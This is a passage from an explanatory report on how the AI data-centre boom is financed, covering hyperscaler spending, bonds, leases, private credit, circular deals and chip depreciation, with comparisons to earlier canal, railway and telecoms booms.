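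Customers' contracts offset some of the risk. If a cloud company has promised to buy five years of capacity and a customer has promised to rent it for the same five years, a fall in demand hurts the customer first, and the cloud company loses only if the customer can't pay. AI labs have signed many of the largest contracts, so cloud companies depend on the labs' ability to pay.

### How much revenue would be enough?

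A rough calculation shows what the cloud companies need. Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft plan to invest about $590 billion in 2026. An investment of K that lasts n years, financed at a cost of capital r, pays for itself if it brings in this much each year after running costs:

K × r / (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

Let the cost of capital be 10%, and let the money be divided as Alphabet's was, with 65% going on servers that last six years and 35% on buildings that last, say, twenty. The servers cost $384 billion and must bring in $88 billion a year. The buildings cost $206 billion and must bring in $24 billion. That makes $112 billion a year after running costs. If electricity, staff and other running costs take 40 cents of every dollar of revenue, which leaves a cash margin of 60%, the companies need about $187 billion of revenue a year. (AWS's reported margin of 39% is lower partly because it also subtracts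 depreciation, which this calculation already covers.)

The three companies' cloud businesses have annualised revenue of about $440 billion, so they would need to grow by 43% to reach the target. The table shows how the answer changes with the assumptions.

| Assumptions | New revenue needed per year | Growth in cloud revenue that would supply it |
|---|---|---|
| As above | $187 billion | 43% |
| Cost of capital of 15% | $224 billion | 51% |
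| Servers last four years | $242 billion | 55% |
| Servers earn a fifth less each year | $265 billion in the first year | 60% |
| Cash margin of 40% | $281 billion | 64% |
| Servers last four years and cash margin is 40% | $363 billion | 83% |

Cloud revenue grew by 56% in the year to the third quarter of 2026. If it did so again, the companies would recover their investment under the first three sets of assumptions but not under the rest. The outcome therefore depends on how long chips last and how quickly their earnings fall when better ones appear. It also depends on competition, because a price war would reduce both the margin and what older servers can earn.

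The target is too high in some ways, because part of the $590 billion pays for Amazon's warehouses, the computers behind Google's search engine and the replacement of old equipment, none of which has to bring in new cloud revenue. But the growth figure includes TPU sales and payments that labs make with investors' money, so it overstates how well the companies are doing.

Earlier spending looks better on the same calculation. The three companies invested about $337 billion in 2025, which would require $107 billion of new revenue a year under the first set of assumptions. Their annualised cloud revenue rose by about $157 billion over the following year, more than the $138 billion they would have needed even if servers lasted only four years. Returns have lagged spending in the sense that cash is going out faster than it comes in, but the investments made up to 2025 seem to be earning roughly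 what they should.

Each year's spending requires new revenue on top of what the previous year's spending required. If cloud revenue reaches $627 billion and the three companies then invest $800 billion in 2027, they will need another $254 billion a year, or growth of about 40% again. Jassy expects AWS to grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028. If the three companies' growth slowed to 20%, they would have spent $800 billion to add about $125 billion a year, half of what they needed.

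## Financing and equipment compared with earlier booms

If AI revenue grew too slowly to pay for the new data centres, the way companies had raised the money would determine who took the loss. The investment would keep more of its value if the equipment stayed useful for longer.

### Who lost money in the earlier booms

Taxpayers and bondholders paid for the failed American canals. Indiana settled with its creditors in 1847 by giving them new state bonds for half of what it owed and a claim on the Wabash and Erie Canal for the other half. Railways soon took the canal's traffic and it closed in the 1870s, so the claim on it proved to be worth very little.

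British railway investors had no taxpayer backing. Those who had bought part-paid shares could lose more than they had put in, because they still owed the remaining instalments. When the American utility holding companies failed, their shareholders lost the most, while the local power companies mostly kept running. The telecoms bust hurt shareholders, bondholders, banks, and equipment makers that had lent money to their own customers.

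The hyperscalers started from a much stronger position because they funded most of their early AI spending from cash flow. If a company loses $10 billion on a data centre it bought with its own cash, its shareholders bear the loss and no lender goes unpaid. Aldasoro and colleagues found that the five hyperscalers had historically carried much less debt than other American companies.

### From cash to bonds

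That began to change in the second half of 2025. Oracle sold $18 billion of bonds in September, Meta sold $30 billion in October, and Alphabet and Amazon together sold more than $30 billion in November, according to Quartz (2026). Amazon then issued about $54 billion in March 2026. Alphabet also sold a 100-year bond.

At first this borrowing posed little danger to the largest companies. Fortune (2026) reports that Alphabet's long-term debt rose from $10.9 billion to $46.5 billion during 2025, but that the company held about $126 billion of cash at year-end, enough to repay all of that debt.

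In November 2026 the US Federal Reserve (the Fed) published its first close look at how companies are financing data centres. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion*, reports that companies had issued more than $680 billion of debt for advanced computing by October, about five times the 2023 total. This borrowing made up 31% of the year's bond issues by financially sound companies outside finance, up from less than 6% in 2023.

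Bond buyers demand much higher interest from some borrowers than from others. *The $50 Billion Week and the Buildout's Debt Challenge* (Moltzen, 2026) describes eight days in October and November when Microsoft, Oracle, Meta and Alphabet borrowed $50 billion plus €15 billion. Oracle agreed to pay 8.65% a year on notes due in 2046. Meta is paying 7.35% on notes due the same year, and Microsoft is paying 6.15%. At these rates, Oracle would pay $250 million a year more than Microsoft on $10 billion of debt.

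The BIS annual report tracks a different measure of risk, the price of credit default swaps. These contracts pay out if a borrower defaults, so they cost more when traders think default is more likely. The report's graph compares AI companies that have sound credit ratings with an index of similar companies in other industries. Prices for some AI companies had begun to rise by mid-2026, but the graph's scale runs only from a fall of 0.2 percentage points to a rise of 0.2, so the increase was small.

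By the end of November, traders were much more worried about some companies. Protecting $10 million of Oracle's debt for five years cost about $1 million up front and $100,000 a year, Moltzen reports. In July 2024, the buyer would have received $260,000 up front instead. The same protection for the debt of CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing power, cost $2.3 million up front and $500,000 a year. For Nvidia's debt, it cost $156,000 up front and $100,000 a year.

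At these prices, if lenders lose 60% of their money in a default, a buyer of the Oracle contract breaks even when the chance of default within five years is about one in four. The break-even chance is about two in three for CoreWeave and one in ten for Nvidia. The true chances are probably lower, because sellers charge extra for taking the risk.

### Leases and guarantees

Amazon, Alphabet, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Oracle have also promised more than $3 trillion that they don't yet owe, according to the Fed. More than $1 trillion of this is for leases that they have signed but that haven't started.

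These leases are a little like the unpaid instalments on railway shares in the 1840s, because in both cases someone has promised to keep paying for construction long after enthusiasm may have faded. The main difference is who made the promise. A railway investor with £100 might owe another £900, whereas Microsoft, which has the most leases yet to start, is among the most profitable companies in the world.

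The advisory firm Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *How to Read an AI Headline*, recalculated the total from the seven companies' filings and got $3.18 trillion.

| Type of promise | Amount |
|---|---|
| Leases that haven't started | $1.14 trillion |
| Contracts to buy chips, energy and other supplies | $1.93 trillion |
| Guarantees for other companies | $0.115 trillion |

The $3 trillion adds up decades of payments at face value, and the companies will get something for most of the money, so it should not be read as hidden debt. At an interest rate of 6%, $100 due in fifteen years is worth only about $42 today. If a cloud company has promised $10 billion for chips that turn out to be worth $6 billion, it loses $4 billion.

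The total is growing quickly, however. Shaping Tomorrow's *Off the Books* (2026) cites the rating agency Moody's, which counted $662 billion in unstarted data centre leases at the five largest hyperscalers at the end of 2025. The $1.14 trillion figure is for June 2026, though part of the difference comes from counting seven companies instead of five.

A lease can shift risk from the hyperscaler to the developer and its lenders. According to the BIS, outside developers are building more of the data centres and leasing them to hyperscalers on long contracts with exit clauses. Suppose a developer borrows $10 billion to build a data centre, and the tenant may leave after four years. If the tenant leaves when the developer owes $9 billion and the building is worth $6 billion, the lenders could lose $3 billion.

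The tenant may guarantee the building's value to reassure the lenders. If it has guaranteed $8 billion in this example, it pays $2 billion when it leaves and the lenders lose only $1 billion. Meta gave such a guarantee for its Louisiana campus, where its first lease runs for just four years. Cape Fear Advisors point out that Meta could owe up to $28 billion, but it considers a payment improbable and has recorded no liability.

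Lichtenberg reports that high-yield bond funds, life insurers and private lenders hold the riskier parts of the developers' debt. The BIS complains that companies disclose little about these deals, and it sees a risk that borrowers pledge the same asset to more than one lender. It also worries that many engineering and construction contractors have weak finances and could fail soon after the hyperscalers cut their orders, even if the hyperscalers were in no danger.

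### Private credit

Private credit funds lend directly to companies, usually small and medium-sized ones, and keep the loans until the borrowers repay them. Aldasoro and colleagues found that the funds' outstanding loans to AI-related companies had grown from almost nothing to over $200 billion, or nearly 8% of all private credit. They projected that these loans would reach $300–600 billion by 2030.

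Lenders charged AI companies an average of 6.2 percentage points above a benchmark interest rate, compared with 6.1 points for other borrowers. The loans ran for about the same time, 4.7 years against 4.8, and were about as likely to have collateral. But the average AI loan was almost twice as large, at $169 million. The BIS economists found no significant difference in interest rates after allowing for the size of the loan and the age and location of the borrower.

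Lenders seem to regard AI companies as average risks, while shareholders pay prices that make sense only if those companies earn exceptional profits. Aldasoro and colleagues conclude that either lenders are underestimating the risk or shareholders are overestimating the profits.

High share prices and risky loans can coexist, though. Suppose a company owes $100 million and has a 30% chance of being worth $2 billion and a 70% chance of being worth $20 million. Its shares are worth $570 million on average, because shareholders keep everything above the debt if it succeeds. Its lenders get back at most what they are owed, and they lose $56 million on average. A spread of 6.2 points brings them only about $29 million over 4.7 years, so they are charging far too little even though the high share price is justified.

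Lenders and stock investors may also be looking at different companies. The loan data cover borrowers that PitchBook, a data provider, classifies under artificial intelligence, big data or cloud technology, and many of them are fairly small. Much of the excitement in the stock market is about giants such as Nvidia and Microsoft. An average interest rate for a small software company doesn't contradict a high share price for Nvidia, so the mismatch between loan rates and share prices is weaker evidence of a mistake than it first appears.

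The risk to private lenders has grown. The BIS reported in June that direct lending funds had quadrupled their loans to the AI and information technology sectors in five years, to about 15% of their portfolios. Some of the funds that take money from individual savers were already selling assets because so many investors wanted to withdraw.

### A circular deal and a vendor loan

Circular financing is the part of the AI boom that people most often compare with the 1990s. In one of the largest examples, Microsoft had committed $13 billion to OpenAI by September 2025 and paid $11.6 billion of it, according to Microsoft's quarterly filing. OpenAI spent its money largely on computing power, much of it rented from Microsoft, which reported the rent as cloud revenue.

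Microsoft and OpenAI signed a new agreement in October 2025. Microsoft's investment became a stake of about 27% in OpenAI, worth around $135 billion, and OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. Microsoft added this commitment to its order backlog. To provide the services, Microsoft has to buy chips and lease data centres, which it will have to pay for even if OpenAI can't pay Microsoft.

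In 1998, the telecoms equipment maker Lucent similarly agreed to lend up to $2 billion to Winstar, a young company that sold wireless broadband to offices, so that Winstar could build its network with Lucent's equipment and services. Lucent counted the equipment as sales. A US appeals court later found that Lucent had made Winstar buy equipment before it needed any, to help Lucent meet its revenue targets. Winstar went bankrupt in April 2001 owing Lucent about $700 million, and its business sold for $42.5 million that December.

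| | Lucent and Winstar | Microsoft and OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier's money | Loans of up to $2 billion | $13 billion for a stake |
| Share of the order that this money could cover | Most of it | About 5% |
| Supplier's annual profit | $1.2 billion (2000) | $102 billion (2025) |
| Customer's annual revenue | $0.8 billion (2000) | About $13 billion (2025) |

Microsoft bought a stake in OpenAI, while Lucent lent money to its customers. A loan falls due on a fixed date, so it can push a struggling customer into bankruptcy, whereas a shareholder can't demand its money back. Microsoft also gains if OpenAI succeeds, while Lucent could at best get its money back with interest. But shareholders are paid last in a bankruptcy, so Microsoft would probably recover less of its investment than a lender would.

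Microsoft could also lose its whole $13 billion without much trouble, since it earns that much in less than two months. Lucent promised its customers a total of about $8 billion in credit, nearly seven times its annual profit. When several customers failed together, the losses helped bring Lucent close to bankruptcy.

The comparison of customers is less favorable to the AI companies. Winstar had paying customers too, and its credit line from Lucent was less than three times Winstar's annual revenue. OpenAI's new order with Microsoft was about nineteen times OpenAI's 2025 revenue. OpenAI may well be able to pay because its revenue has been growing very quickly, but it is relying on growth much more than Winstar did. Microsoft's own money can cover very little of the order, so nearly all of the payment has to come from OpenAI's users and other investors.

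A newer deal in Ohio looks more like vendor financing. SB Energy is building a campus there that OpenAI will rent. According to filings reviewed by Cape Fear Advisors, Nvidia promised in August 2026 to pay up to $105 billion if OpenAI becomes insolvent or stops paying. The guarantee takes effect as the leases start and shrinks over 20 years. Nvidia doesn't have to lend any money, but its guarantee makes it easier to finance a campus that will presumably contain many Nvidia chips.

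Nvidia earned about $120 billion in the financial year to January 2026, so it could cover even the maximum payment with a year's profit. But it would probably have to pay when its own sales were falling. If OpenAI couldn't afford its rent, other AI companies would most likely be in trouble too and would stop ordering chips. Lucent had the same problem in 2001, when its customers defaulted on their loans and stopped buying equipment at the same time.

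Chip makers often guarantee the resale value of chips that borrowers pledge to lenders, according to *美联储重磅报告* (樊, 2026), a Chinese summary of the Fed's report. These guarantees have the same weakness, because that value would fall in a bust.

The BIS estimates that circular deals account for a sizeable share of the AI sector's financing and future revenue. The European Central Bank's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) adds that these deals make it hard to tell how much real demand there is.

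### How long AI chips stay useful

A chip can stop being useful because it breaks, because newer chips make it uneconomical to run, or because its owner needs the space and power for a better one. Companies have to guess when this will happen so they can spread the chip's cost over its useful life, and their guesses differ.

Amazon lengthened the expected life of its servers from five years to six in 2024. A year later it went back to five years for some of them, saying that technology was developing faster, particularly in AI. In January 2025 Meta instead lengthened the expected life of most of its servers, to five and a half years. It expected the change to reduce that year's depreciation by about $2.9 billion, which raised its reported profit without bringing in more cash.

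Amazon and Meta might both be right about their own equipment. Amazon rents many of its chips to customers who can switch to newer ones, while Meta can move old chips to easier work, such as choosing which advertisements to show. But their disagreement suggests that nobody knows very precisely how long the equipment will stay useful.

The investor Michael Burry argued in November 2025 that AI chips last only two to three years. He estimated that the big technology companies would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. On $100 billion of servers, a company records depreciation of about $17 billion a year if it assumes a six-year life and about $33 billion if it assumes three years.

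According to Meta's 2024 paper on its Llama 3 models, training the largest model on 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days. Roughly half of the interruptions came from faults in the chips or their memory. At that rate, about 8% of the chips would develop a fault each year. Technicians can fix many of these faults, and training is unusually hard on chips, so breakdowns alone probably don't limit most chips to three years of use.

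Rental prices are better evidence of whether customers still want older chips. An H100 cost as much as $8 an hour to rent during the shortage of 2023 and around $2 by late 2024. A company that had bought its chips expecting to charge $8 would have earned far less than it planned. But much of the fall came from new supply easing the shortage rather than from the chip's age.

CoreWeave's chief executive said in November 2025 that the company had signed new customers for a batch of H100s at 95% of the original price when the first contract ended, and that customers had taken all of its A100s, a chip from 2020. CoreWeave has borrowed heavily to buy chips, so it has an interest in saying that they last. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had the opposite interest because he had new chips to sell. He joked in March 2025 that nobody would take the H100's generation of chips even for free once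 the next one was widely available.

Running an old chip is cheap. An H100 and its share of the server and cooling use about 1.5 kilowatts, which costs around 12 cents an hour at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. Even after paying for staff and repairs, an owner would keep an H100 running at a rent far below $2 an hour, because the chip is already paid for.

A power shortage can lead owners to replace working chips sooner. Suppose a site's old chips bring in $12,000 a year, after running costs, for every kilowatt it can use. New chips would bring in $40,000 but cost $25,000 a year to own, leaving $15,000. If the site can't get more power, the owner earns more by replacing the old chips. If it could get more power, the owner would keep them and add new ones. In a bust there would be plenty of spare power, so old chips might stay in use for longer.

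Demand now seems strong enough to keep older chips in use. Second Order by TKN's *Hyperscalers Stack* (2026) reports that Amazon's cloud business says it has sold its capacity into 2028. This supports the companies' depreciation assumptions, but it gives little indication of what a five-year-old chip would earn after a slump in demand.

Chips' short lives are a particular problem for lenders. If a chip loses value evenly over six years, it is worth only 22% of its original price after 4.7 years, the average length of a private loan to an AI company. If it loses its value in four years, it is worth nothing by then. A lender who expects most of the repayment at the end therefore can't rely on the chips as security. Some loans avoid this problem because the borrower repays them gradually from the rent customers pay.

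### What a bust would leave behind

Railways left embankments, tunnels and stations that people used for generations, and the fibre boom left cables that companies could put into use years later. Suppose hyperscalers spend $1 trillion, with 65% going on servers that last six years and 35% on buildings and power equipment that last twenty, much as in Alphabet's accounts. After six years, the servers are worth nothing and the rest is worth $245 billion, about a quarter of the $1 trillion spent. An asset that lasted forty years would still be worth 85% of its cost after six.

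Some equipment from the earlier booms also went out of date quickly. New owners of fibre networks kept the glass but replaced the lasers and electronics at the ends of the cables. Data centre owners can likewise replace old chips with better ones. But chips and other computing equipment make up most of the cost of an AI data centre, while digging trenches and laying cable made up a large part of the cost of a fibre network.

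The building may also need work before it can take new chips. A rack of H100 servers typically uses about 40 kilowatts, while a rack of Nvidia's next generation uses about 120 and needs liquid cooling. Substations, power lines and grid connections are more adaptable. They can last for decades, and a factory or another data centre could use them, but only at the same location. A new power station is more useful if it can supply the public grid than if it serves only a remote campus with no tenants.

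Even a durable asset can become useless, as the Wabash and Erie Canal did once shippers preferred the railway.

The short life of chips helps in a bust because a glut can clear even if demand does not grow. The table shows how long that would take if companies owned twice the capacity customers wanted and bought nothing new. It assumes that chips last six years and that the companies bought them at an even rate.

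| Growth in demand | With six-year chips | With equipment that never wears out |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 years | Never |
| 20% a year | 1.8 years | 3.8 years |
| 50% a year | 1.2 years | 1.7 years |

The wait would be longer than the figures in the middle column, because spending has grown so fast that most AI chips are fairly new. It would still be much shorter than the wait after the fibre boom, when better equipment kept increasing the capacity of cables already in the ground.

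A quick recovery for cloud companies would hurt chip makers, which in this example would sell them nothing for one to three years. Anyone who had lent to the chip makers or built factories for them would share the loss. Users would also benefit less than they did from the fibre bust. Computing would be cheap for a few years, but someone would then have to pay for new chips, and prices would rise again unless those chips were much cheaper.

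### Could today's companies absorb the losses?

The four largest hyperscalers can survive losses that would have ruined the railway and telecoms companies. If Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta had to write off half of the roughly $730 billion they plan to invest in 2026, they would lose about $365 billion, which is close to their combined earnings in their latest full financial years. All four would still have profitable businesses, whereas WorldCom and Global Crossing had little to fall back on except the networks that were losing money.

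Their profits protect them less than this suggests, because some of those profits depend on AI. If the labs failed, cloud companies would lose a large source of revenue in the same year they had to write off their data centres. Debt also weakens this protection. Michael Barr, a governor of the Fed, expects the debt of the seven largest AI firms to exceed $800 billion by the end of 2026, and that excludes the $3 trillion of leases and other commitments.

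The rest of the industry is much weaker. Oracle, CoreWeave, the AI labs, the data centre developers and the building contractors depend on continued growth, and most owe a lot of money or would need to raise more. They look far more like the telecoms companies of 1999. A bust could begin with them and reach the stronger companies through guarantees, unpaid rent and lost orders. The Fed says the largest technology firms may absorb losses in a downturn, which would protect lenders at the expense of those firms' shareholders.

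Some losses would reach the wider financial system. Lichtenberg reports that the largest American banks have nearly $1 trillion of exposure to technology companies, data centre developers, private credit funds and utilities. Much of that is presumably safe, since it includes lending to companies as strong as Microsoft. The ECB says banks may have little direct exposure to a fall in AI assets but could still suffer through their links with funds and insurers. Investors' money is more spread out than in the 1840s but harder to trace. Barr warned that this difficulty in tracing exposures could make a sell-off worse because nobody would know who was in trouble.

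On balance, the financing of the AI boom is still safer than that of the railway or fibre booms, mainly because a few very profitable companies back so much of it. That advantage has shrunk since 2025 and will keep shrinking if spending grows faster than cash flow. Companies could slow this decline by selling shares instead of bonds. In January, Aldasoro and colleagues thought that share sales might be too slow and expensive, but by October Meta was selling $35 billion of stock, according to Second Order by TKN. Meta never has to repay that money, so if its data centres disappoint, its shareholders will bear the loss.
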